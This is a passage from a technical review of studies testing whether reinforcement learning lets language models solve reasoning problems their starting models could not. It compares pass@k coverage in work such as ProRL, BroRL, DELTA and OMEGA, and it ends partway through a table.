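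The result depends on the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The grader checked each chain of thought three times, and the team reports results for chains that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. Repeating the check reduces random errors, but the grader is likely to repeat any systematic error.

If the grader accepted 2% of flawed solutions, 100 lucky answers (correct answers with flawed reasoning) would have an 87% chance of including at least one that passed. Such errors would favour the model with more lucky answers, usually the starting model, so they cannot explain the trained model's lead. Some of that lead could come from the grader rejecting valid solutions, because its instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, which would penalise short but valid answers. Wen and colleagues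 checked difficult cases by hand, but they concentrated on lucky answers, so their check gives little evidence of how often the grader rejects valid work.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, they checked the problems each model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the 6 hardest remaining problems they could judge, the starting model had valid solutions for 5 and the trained model for 4. These samples are small, but they show that not all of the starting models' rare successes were luck.

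The coding results are harder to dismiss, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. But they don't all agree. Wen and colleagues point to a separate project, AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model stayed ahead of its starting model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

### Coverage can rise or fall

Cheng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base and two models trained from it, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and coding. Each model made 1,024 attempts at every problem.

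| Test | pass@1: start | Maths | Maths and coding | pass@1,024: start | Maths | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

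The pass rate rose in every case, but coverage rose in some and fell in others. With Google's Gemma 3, mathematics training lowered coverage on all three mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a task from a collection of automatically checked reasoning problems, it raised coverage from 16% to 30% even though pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the trained model leads on one attempt and the original model overtakes it with more attempts.

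The changes on AIME are too small to interpret. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model trained on mathematics failed to solve two problems that the starting model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, it solved two problems that the starting model had not, one 24 times and the other once. If gains and losses were equally likely, two changes would go in the same direction half the time.

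One of the lost problems is about colourings of an octagon, and the starting model had solved it once. Wen and colleagues show another Qwen model using invalid counting to reach the correct answer to what appears to be the same problem. The starting model may therefore have solved at least some of the lost mathematics problems by luck.

Individual coding problems give clearer evidence. On one CodeContests problem, the starting model succeeded on 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and coding, it never succeeded, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, successes rose from 0 to 74. Chance cannot plausibly explain either change. Of the 377 problems, this version failed to solve 22 that the starting model had solved, and solved 12 that the starting model had not.

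BoxNet provides the strongest evidence for wider coverage. The mathematics-trained Qwen model gained 17 points on this task, where the original model rarely succeeded. But the share of problems the original model solved was still rising, from 30.1% at 256 attempts to 34.0% at 1,024, so it may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems with more attempts.

### New routes and rare routes

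To see how training changed the solutions, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from the starting Qwen model and 16 from the version trained on mathematics to each of 240 questions from six tests. A language model described the main strategy of each response and grouped the descriptions into routes, without information about which model had produced them. For example, searching through every case and simplifying a formula would count as different routes to the same answer. Incorrect routes were also counted.

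After training, the average number of routes per question fell by 0.58, from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the decrease: 0.38 to 0.78). Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a route that did not appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding problem, the starting model always compared matching positions directly, while the trained model used a binary search in 11 of 16 responses.

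Sixteen samples are too few to show that a route is new. If the starting model takes a route 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 responses will take it. A second batch of 16 responses from the starting model would be a useful control, since some of them would also take routes absent from the first batch. In the binary-search example, the data suggest that the starting model took that route less than about 17% of the time, compared with 69% after training. That is a large increase, but the starting model may already have used the route occasionally.

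A theorem in the same paper shows that shifts of this kind can widen or narrow coverage without adding any strategies. It uses the simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, and it assumes that every valid strategy leads to a correct answer. In the limit of a vanishing penalty for drifting from the starting model, training keeps a favoured set of strategies and removes the rest. The surviving strategies keep their relative proportions. If S is the favoured set for a problem and M is the set of valid strategies, the success rate after training is

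$$R_{\text{after}} = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where π₀ is the probability the starting model gives to a set of strategies.

Suppose the starting model uses strategy A 95% of the time, B 4.9% and C 0.1%, and only C solves a certain problem. If training favours B and C, the probability of C rises to 2%, and the chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts rises from 10% to 87%. If training favours A and B, the model can no longer solve the problem. Which strategies training favours depends on which ones worked on the training problems and on how similar the model's internal features for those problems are to its features for this one.

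The theorem turns this into conditions on a whole test. With 1,024 attempts, coverage rises by more than 5 points if at least 20% of problems have success rates of 0.024% or less before training and no more than 5% of all problems have success rates of 0.29% or less after training. Coverage falls by more than 10 points if at least 20% of problems lose all their valid strategies and no more than 5% of all problems had success rates of 0.29% or less before training. Large changes in coverage therefore come from problems with very low success rates, which contribute almost nothing to the average pass rate.

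This counterexample shows that coverage can rise without new strategies. It can't show that real training never creates them, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

### Problems that become solvable on the first attempt

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a model's internal activity, gives a simple example of existing solutions becoming more common. It found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token. The starting model solved all 29 when the team sampled 64 answers instead.

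These problems were not especially hard for the starting model, which solved them on 23.5% of single attempts on average and solved 78% of them within eight attempts. A wrong greedy answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the result is little evidence about problems that a model solves extremely rarely.

Part of a measured gain can also come from better formatting. In a short run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues found that training mainly strengthened internal features linked to formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around a final answer. When they added those features to the starting model's activations without training it, accuracy under a strict grader that required the right format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A longer run of 2,000 steps raised accuracy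 regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so formatting did not account for all of the improvement from training.

How the grader treats badly formatted answers affects comparisons between starting and trained models. A strict grader lowers the starting model's pass@1, but this effect shrinks over many attempts because one well-formatted correct answer is enough. Some of a trained model's lead with few attempts may disappear with more attempts for this reason alone.

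### What a limited number of attempts can establish

A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% yields no success in 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time:

$$(1-0.001)^{1024} \approx 0.36$$

"Never solved" in such a test does not mean "impossible". What the failures do provide is an upper limit on the success rate. With n independent attempts and no success, the 95% upper limit is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

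The limit is about 4.6% for 64 attempts and 0.29% for 1,024. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million attempts at each problem.

Chance can also make equally good models look different. If two models both have a 0.1% success rate on a problem, there is a 23% chance that the first solves it at least once in 1,024 attempts and the second doesn't, and the same chance of the opposite. Across 100 such problems, the second model would appear to lose about 23 and gain about 23. Chance could explain some of the four AIME problems that the trained model lost in the study by Yue and colleagues.

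Testers can reduce this uncertainty by drawing a second, independent set of attempts for the problems that appear to have changed. They should also report the number of successes, because going from 0 to 24 successes in 1,024 attempts is much stronger evidence of a change than going from 0 to 1. In the AIME 2025 example, 24 successes is a rate of 2.3%, about eight times the upper limit for the starting model, so training very probably raised the success rate on that problem. But we can't tell from the starting model's failures whether training created the solution.

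Yue and colleagues base their claim about existing solutions on realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Within that range, starting models in their results often solve more problems than models that have had relatively short training.

For training, the relevant number of attempts is the number the run will make. The longest ScaleRL run made roughly 290 attempts at each training problem. If a solution's probability stayed at one in a million, it would have only a 0.03% chance of appearing in that many attempts. In practice, training could reward it only if learning from other problems first made it much more likely.

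## Long training runs that report newly solved problems

A long run gives rare solutions more chances to appear and gives the model more time to learn skills from other problems that make those solutions likelier. NVIDIA has tested this in a programme called ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), and later papers describe the claims in the original 2025 ProRL paper. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a science and mathematics model partly on ProRL's plan, performance kept improving over thousands of training steps. *CoScale-RL* (2026) attributes to ProRL the stronger claim that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) adds that the range reportedly widened most where the starting model was weak.

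### Eight runs with resets between them

NVIDIA's July 2025 paper *Scaling Up RL* describes the training. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and could already reason at length, because DeepSeek had distilled it from R1 by fine-tuning it on the larger model's solutions. NVIDIA then trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks: 40,000 mathematics problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 tasks that involved following precise instructions, such as writing an essay in three paragraphs.

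The training consisted of eight consecutive runs, and the team usually changed something when progress stopped or the model's behaviour got worse. During the third run, for example, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so the team added a penalty for attempts that did not end properly. When scores levelled off after the fifth run, the team doubled the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 32. For the last run, it went back to 16 attempts and doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens. The improvement over the eight runs came from a series of different training setups, so it is poor evidence about the performance ceiling of any single one.

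Throughout, NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training maximised

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where D_KL measures how far the current model π_θ has moved from the reference π_ref, and β, set to 0.0001, is the strength of the penalty. The reference was initially the starting model. As training continued, the distance grew, and NVIDIA observed that the penalty could come to dominate the loss, so that the model changed less and less.

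A reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. The distance drops to zero, and the penalty then pulls the model towards that copy instead of the original model. NVIDIA also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size and direction of each update.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, derive what such a penalty permits in an idealised case with one problem, all-or-nothing rewards and a fixed reference. If the starting success rate is p, the best success rate p′ under the penalty satisfies

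$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a strong penalty of β = 0.5, the odds of success can grow by a factor of at most 7.4, so a success rate of 1% could rise to at most 6.9%. Resetting the reference once would raise that limit to 36%, and resetting it twice would raise it to 80%. With NVIDIA's β, however, the factor is e^10,000, so even a fixed reference would hardly limit the result in this idealised case. The resets therefore probably helped by making training steadier.

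The direct evidence for resets comes from the first run. Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when NVIDIA extended the run without a reset, and a reset restored progress. Because each reset changed both the reference model and the optimizer, the experiment can't separate their effects. The team also used parts of its final benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and Codeforces, to decide when to intervene, which may have slightly inflated the final scores on those tests.

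### Why puzzles improved most

NVIDIA reports average gains of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 18.1 in following instructions, 25.1 in science and 54.8 in logic puzzles. NVIDIA also gives the mathematics gain as 15.7 points in the same document, so these figures are approximate. For the same pair of models, Wu and colleagues measured a rise from 54.5% to 65.4% on five mathematics tests.

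The gains were uneven partly because the starting model had more left to learn about puzzles. DeepSeek's distillation had already made it fairly good at mathematics. NVIDIA also trained and tested the model on the same 96 types of puzzle, taken from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles of about 100 types. The large gain on puzzles shows that the model learned those types well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar ones.

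Training did not always produce large gains on tasks where the model started out weak. NVIDIA found that the trained model often made no meaningful progress on puzzles about games, code and abstract patterns. After 3,000 training steps, a later ProRL model still averaged 5% on the abstract patterns and 26% on the games, compared with 97% on algebra.

Part of the improvement came from learning the required answer format. The starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles, and NVIDIA noticed that it put its answers in a box, as is usual for mathematics problems, instead of between the tags the checker required. Training quickly corrected this.

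Wu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by clarifying the instructions and accepting other notations. With these changes, the starting model factorised numbers correctly on 98% of first attempts, against 100% for the trained model, so any gain much larger than two points on that task would come mostly from format. The rates were 14% and 100% on a graph-colouring puzzle, and 15% and 92% on writing palindromes, so on those tasks the trained model had clearly learned more than the answer format. NVIDIA did not report the starting model's score under a lenient checker across all 96 types, so the share of the 54.8 points that comes from format is unknown.

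The July document gives average scores only. It therefore shows that the model succeeded more often, but it can't show whether coverage grew.

### When more steps stopped helping

By October 2025, NVIDIA's own researchers were describing a plateau. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training ProRLv2, a later model that had already gone through 3,000 training steps, in two ways. One kept the ProRL recipe with 16 attempts per problem. The other used 512 attempts per problem, which they call broadened reinforcement learning, or BroRL.

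| Continued training | Extra steps | Hours on 64 GPUs | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 attempts | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 attempts | 134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 attempts | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

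With 16 attempts, the mathematics score stayed at about 62.0 and the puzzle score rose and then fell, while all three averages kept rising with 512 attempts. The final scores in the last row took 40 more hours than the longest run with 16 attempts, but BroRL was already ahead at 98 hours.

Part of BroRL's advantage over ProRL is efficiency. Attempts are usable for training only if their group includes both correct and incorrect ones, which is more likely in a group of 512 than in a smaller one. As a result, 62% of BroRL's attempts were usable, compared with 41% of ProRL's. Generating many attempts at the same problem also kept the processors busier and nearly doubled the generation speed. Based on the published step counts and times, BroRL learned from about 2.2 times as many usable attempts per hour as ProRL.

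The average gains are small, at 1.3 points in mathematics and 2.2 points in coding. Nearly all of the mathematics gain comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems that makes up one-sixth of the average. Its score rose by 7.9 points, while scores on the other five mathematics tests changed by between −1.5 and +1.1 points. The coding gain is more convincing because scores on all four coding tests rose, by between 1.6 and 3.1 points.

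Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal training time on more than 10,000 problems. BroRL's pass rate was 0.33 percentage points higher. The p-value was below one in a million, which rules out luck in sampling the answers, but the difference could still come from luck in training because the comparison used only one run of each method.

The experiment also changed the batch size and learning rate along with the number of attempts. BroRL used fewer problems per step, but its total batch was still eight times as large, and the team raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Khatri and colleagues had found that a larger batch alone can raise the ceiling. The team tested only 16 and 512 attempts, so we don't know how many are enough.

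### The mass-balance theorem

Liu and colleagues support BroRL with a theorem about how one update changes the probability of a correct answer. It treats a problem as a single choice among many tokens, each either correct or incorrect. The model samples N tokens, receives a reward R_c for each correct one and R_w for each incorrect one, and makes one small update of size η. The total probability of all correct tokens, Q_pos, then changes by

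$$\Delta Q_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,(T_1 + T_2 + T_3)$$

The three terms are

$$T_1 = Q_{\text{neg}}\,s_c\,(R_c - S_R)$$

$$T_2 = Q_{\text{pos}}\,s_w\,(S_R - R_w)$$

$$T_3 = S_R\,(Q_{\text{pos}}\,u_w - Q_{\text{neg}}\,u_c)$$

Q_neg is the total probability of the incorrect tokens. For the tokens the model sampled, s_c is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct ones, and s_w is the same sum for the incorrect ones. For the tokens it did not sample, the corresponding sums are u_c and u_w. S_R is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability.

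The first and second terms are never negative. The first is the effect of rewarding correct samples, which takes probability from incorrect tokens. The second is the effect of penalising incorrect samples, which frees probability for the correct tokens.

The third term can do harm. When the sampled tokens earned a positive reward overall, the update lowers the scores of all unsampled tokens. If these include a correct token with high probability, the correct set can lose more probability than it gains.

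Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.5, and 30 incorrect answers with probability 0.01 each. Correct answers earn a reward of +1 and incorrect answers −1. If the model makes one attempt and samples A, then S_R is 0.2. The three terms are 0.0096, 0 and −0.0146, so the total probability of a correct answer falls by about 0.005η. A becomes more likely, but B loses more probability than A gains. If the model makes two attempts and samples both A and B, the total rises by about 0.014η.

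More attempts make such losses less likely because the model rarely misses a common answer many times in a row. A token with probability p contributes on average

$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

to the sums for unsampled tokens. With 16 attempts, this contribution is largest for a token with a probability of 11%, where it is 0.0019. With 512 attempts, the largest possible value is about 0.000002, for a token with a probability of 0.4%. The harmful term therefore almost disappears.

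The theorem covers only one update and approximates its effect as linear. A real attempt contains thousands of tokens, most of which are neither correct nor incorrect on their own. The theorem also gives each problem its own set of scores, so it leaves out the interference between problems that arises because a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. A rare correct solution can also become rarer even when the total probability of correct answers rises.

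The team also simulated 1,000 updates, rather than a single step, for a choice among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct tokens lost probability during the simulation when each update used few attempts, but all of them gained when each used very many. The simulation still had only one problem, so it could not show interference between problems either.

### Problems gained and lost

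Wu and colleagues tested directly whether ProRL widened coverage. They gave the starting model and two ProRL models up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at each problem in other subjects. They compared each ProRL model with the starting model and counted the problems that only one of the pair solved. They did the same for other reasoning models and their starting models.

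| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Both ProRL models still solved about 93% of the problems that the starting model could solve, but they lost several times as many problems as they gained. Version 2 gained 12 more than version 1 and also lost 12 more, so both solved 2,436 problems, 127 fewer than the starting model.

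Random variation in sampling cannot explain this imbalance, since it would produce about as many gains as losses. Lucky guesses could explain some of it, because the starting model's answers vary more and most of the tests check only the final answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, version 1 lost 26 and gained 3.

On the three coding tests, where lucky passes are rare, version 1 still lost more problems (37) than it gained (16). The ratio was about 2.3 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 overall.

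Wu and colleagues also measured coverage at every number of attempts for several types of puzzle, especially those that the ProRL paper had described as hard for the starting model.

| Puzzle | pass@1: start | ProRL | Most attempts | Coverage: start | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
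| One-dimensional patterns | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, whether a solution counts as new depends heavily on the number of attempts. With eight attempts per puzzle, the starting model solved 2% of the puzzles and the ProRL model solved all of them. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model solved 90%. Training had turned very rare solutions into ones that the model produced nearly every time.

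BoxNet provides the strongest evidence that ProRL widened coverage. The starting model's coverage was still rising at 16,384 attempts per puzzle, having gained an average of 1.9 points with each of the last three doublings. If that pace continued, it would need about four million attempts per puzzle to match ProRL's coverage at 16,384. Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The starting model may have mastered the parts of a solution without being able to combine them reliably, or ProRL may have become better at producing the exact format. They had already repaired many formatting errors in the starting model's answers, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

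ProRL solved 30% of the leg-counting puzzles within two attempts, and still only 30% within 1,024. It behaves almost like the consistent model from the earlier comparison, so it would have very little to learn from further training on these puzzles. The results on family relationships probably overstate the loss, because the answer is one word from a short list and the starting model can find it by guessing.

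ProRL's safeguards against entropy collapse did not stop the model's final answers from becoming more alike. Across 32 attempts at each mathematics problem, the average uncertainty about the next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after training, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The attempts varied more in wording but reached the same answer more often. Some of this convergence is expected, because the trained model was right more often and most of the problems have one correct answer.

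Wu and colleagues also found that coverage losses grew over 300 steps of DAPO training on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. On a set of 675 olympiad problems, coverage within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. At step 30 the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, coverage was above its starting value at some intermediate checkpoints but below it at the end.

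### NVIDIA's reply

The two sides of this dispute share researchers. Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi, who co-wrote the first version of the study by Wu and colleagues, had contributed to NVIDIA's July document. Mingjie Liu and Yi Dong of NVIDIA had joined the study's author list by January 2026, and Fang Wu is also a co-author of *BroRL*. The test is therefore not independent of the programme, but several of the study's authors helped to develop ProRL and had little reason to exaggerate its losses.

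In *BroRL*, Liu and colleagues call the losses "knowledge shrinkage" and argue that they come from making too few attempts per problem. If so, some apparent limits of reinforcement learning are limits of the algorithm's settings. The theorem and the simulation make the argument plausible for one problem in isolation. For real language models, the paper reports only average pass rates, which don't show whether BroRL recovered the lost problems or lost others. Repeating the count of gained and lost problems on the BroRL model would test the argument directly.

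In the idealised result about the KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, and coverage cannot fall. Real losses of coverage must come from something the idealised setting leaves out. The cause may be too few attempts, but it may also be interference between problems, which more attempts per problem might not fix.

### New problems for a model on a plateau

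Two other projects got the same ProRLv2 model improving again by changing its training problems. *RLVE* (2025) used programs that generate problems and adapt them to the model during training. This raised the model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continued training on the old problems raised it by 0.5 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

*Golden Goose* (2026) turned ordinary internet text into 700,000 tasks with checkable answers. Training for 1,100 GPU-hours with these tasks added raised the mathematics score by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for the old data alone. In science, where the original training set was smaller, the gains were 3.5 points with the new tasks and 0.1 without them. The team also found that stronger models exhausted their training problems sooner.

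These results show that too few attempts per problem does not fully explain ProRL's plateau. Fresh problems also ended it, apparently with less compute, although the benchmarks differ. Too few attempts and a lack of fresh problems may be related causes. A model that has mastered most of its problems will often succeed on every attempt in a group, and a larger group is more likely to include an occasional failure.

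### Coverage in larger models

Studies that measure coverage in larger open models have produced conflicting results. The clearest gain is in *AuXSpec*, which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to translate descriptions of programs into conditions that a computer can check. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems that it had not solved before training and failed one that it had. With only eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. The task is narrow, and the gap was shrinking as the trained model approached 100%, but gains outnumbered losses, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found for ProRL.

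*KARL* (2026) reports results for an agent that searches for information, built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in 16. This is a substantial improvement, but in other studies starting models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 attempts are too few to show that wider coverage would last with more attempts.

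In *PRISM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gradually learned to solve programming problems on which its measured pass rate had been zero. These were training problems, and a measured rate of zero does not rule out rare successes. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to solve problems later in a run even when no success was observed at the start, perhaps because it first learns from easier ones.

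General reasoning models show little change or small losses in coverage, the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's coverage within 256 attempts fell from 68.3% before training to 66.8% after. A hybrid of the original and trained models reached 72.5%, with pass@1 only about one point below the trained model's. Some of the lost coverage may therefore be recoverable without further training.

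*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a planned long run because of a coverage test. On 30 problems, the starting model solved 20 within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those 20 and no others. The team concluded that its recipe only made existing solutions more likely. A difference of one problem is weak evidence of a loss. The team also acknowledges that it did not test ProRL's combination of varied tasks, resets and many more steps, so its short run does not show what a long run with a different recipe would have done.

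The gains tend to come from tasks where the starting model had room to improve, such as writing program conditions and BoxNet, while mathematics more often shows losses. This supports ProRL's claim about weak starting points, though the failures on games and abstract patterns show that it does not always hold. A better test would track coverage over several thousand training steps on a larger model, using one set of tasks the model already does well and another it does badly.

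### How far the long runs contradict flattening curves

ProRL's plateau agrees with the finding that a fixed recipe eventually levels off, but it is less certain that the plateau was a true ceiling. The continued run with 16 attempts added 535 steps to 3,000, an increase of 18%. Liu and colleagues note that gains from this kind of training grow roughly with the logarithm of training time. If each doubling of steps added two points, 535 more steps would add about half a point, which is close to the 0.3 points observed in mathematics. Performance that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute would also look flat late in a long run.

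BroRL and the two projects with new problems then improved faster than the old recipe. These gains are compatible with the fitted curves, since each asymptote applies to one recipe and one dataset. They contradict only the stronger view that reinforcement learning could not improve the starting model any further.

A model can also solve new problems while its training curve stays flat, because those problems barely affect the average. ProRL v2 gained 48 of 3,404 problems. If it solved each of them on 1% of attempts, they would add about 0.01 percentage points to the average pass rate, far too little to see in a training curve. The loss of 175 problems could be just as hard to see. ScaleRL's longest run used several times as many GPU-hours as ProRL, but ScaleRL did not measure coverage, so the run's smooth plateau at 0.65 doesn't show which problems the model was gaining or losing.

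Whether a gained problem counts as a new ability depends on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts it only if the starting model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. Hardly any problem could meet that standard under unrestricted sampling, and no finite test could confirm that one did. By the practical standard of a few thousand attempts, ProRL gained some problems but lost more than it gained.

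## Experiments with skills known to be absent at the start

Nobody knows everything in an ordinary pretrained model's training text, so researchers have to infer from samples whether the model could already solve a problem. They have much better grounds for saying that a skill was missing if they invent the task, or also control the pretraining data.

### A puzzle language invented for the test

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of generated programming problems grouped into families that need similar solutions. One group, Manufactoria, comes from a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. Apart from its start and end, a factory has only two kinds of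 part, one that reads and removes a colour from the front of the tape and one that adds a colour to the back. The rules are explained in the prompt, and the model has to design a factory that follows them.

The main experiment used a family of problems called HAS, in which the factory must accept tapes that contain a given colour sequence. The family had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 128 attempts at each test problem. The problems are similar enough to pool the results, and 12,800 failures put the average success rate below about 0.023%, with 95% confidence.

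Training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because there were no successes to reward. The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct.

Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

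A model can still learn when its success rate is below 1%. Each training step had 48 problems, with a group of 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 0.5%, an average of nearly four groups per step contain a success, compared with about one every 13 steps at 0.01%.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for when networks memorise their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones. The comparison is loose because this model failed even on its training problems until the jump.

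The sudden rise is also weak evidence that a new strategy appeared at that moment. In the simplified model by Cheng and colleagues, raising the probability of a valid strategy from 0.1% to 1% takes about four times as long as raising it from 1% to 99%. Steady reinforcement of one very rare strategy would therefore produce the same long flat stretch and sudden rise. The change from no successes in 12,800 attempts to a perfect score is better evidence of a new ability.

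Partial credit did not help with every family. On PREPEND, a harder family, the partial-credit score rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program passed all its tests.

Training on related puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only when those puzzles were similar enough in structure to the target. After training on some basic puzzle families, one version of the model practised recognising colour patterns, and another practised treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two practice families were about equally difficult, but the first version later mastered HAS almost completely, while the second levelled off at a low success rate.

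The team also tried to shorten the flat stretch before the jump. Reusing earlier successful attempts made the jump happen sooner, but the model then improved more slowly than in the standard run. Showing the model its failed test cases also made the jump happen sooner, but training became less stable.

### Where transfer stops

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a trained skill carries over to other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 generated mathematics problems per experiment. They then tested it on harder versions of the training problems, problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, and problems that looked familiar but needed a different approach.

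DELTA includes the same three tests for programs that simulate bouncing balls. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 300 steps on six separate skills, such as handling a rotating container or gravity. The model could already write a few correct programs, so the team used the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

| Test | Mathematics (*OMEGA*) | Bouncing-ball programs (DELTA) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions | Gains vary, e.g. 53 points in logic puzzles and 8 in geometry | 50–75% correct at the next difficulty level, below 10% at the hardest |
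| Combined skills | Mostly little or no gain, at best 15 points | 60–70% correct, from near zero |
| Different approach | Near zero in most cases | Near zero |

Training on harder problems did not always improve results on problems that were harder still. On problems about greatest common divisors, the model solved 3% at the fifth difficulty level before training, and still solved 3% after training on the first four levels.

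In one case, the starting model solved 70% of the matrix problems that needed a different approach from the usual one. Training on the ordinary versions raised its score on the ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the unusual ones by 30 points. *OMEGA* suggests that training can reinforce a familiar method and make the model worse at using alternatives.

These tests measure transfer. The problems that required the new approach appeared only in the test, so the model was never rewarded for using it. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach the approach. The HAS experiment, by contrast, trained the model directly on the kind of problem it could not solve.

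### Teaching the parts before the combination

The clearest experiment on combining skills is by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string of characters, for example by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A model can't work out what func_16 does from its name, so it has to learn each function during the experiment.

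The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates solutions and learns to imitate the correct ones. They provided the function definitions while the model generated solutions but removed them from the fine-tuning examples. They then used GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward to train separate copies of the model on single functions, on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), or on a mixture of both. They tested the models on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

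| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near zero | near zero |
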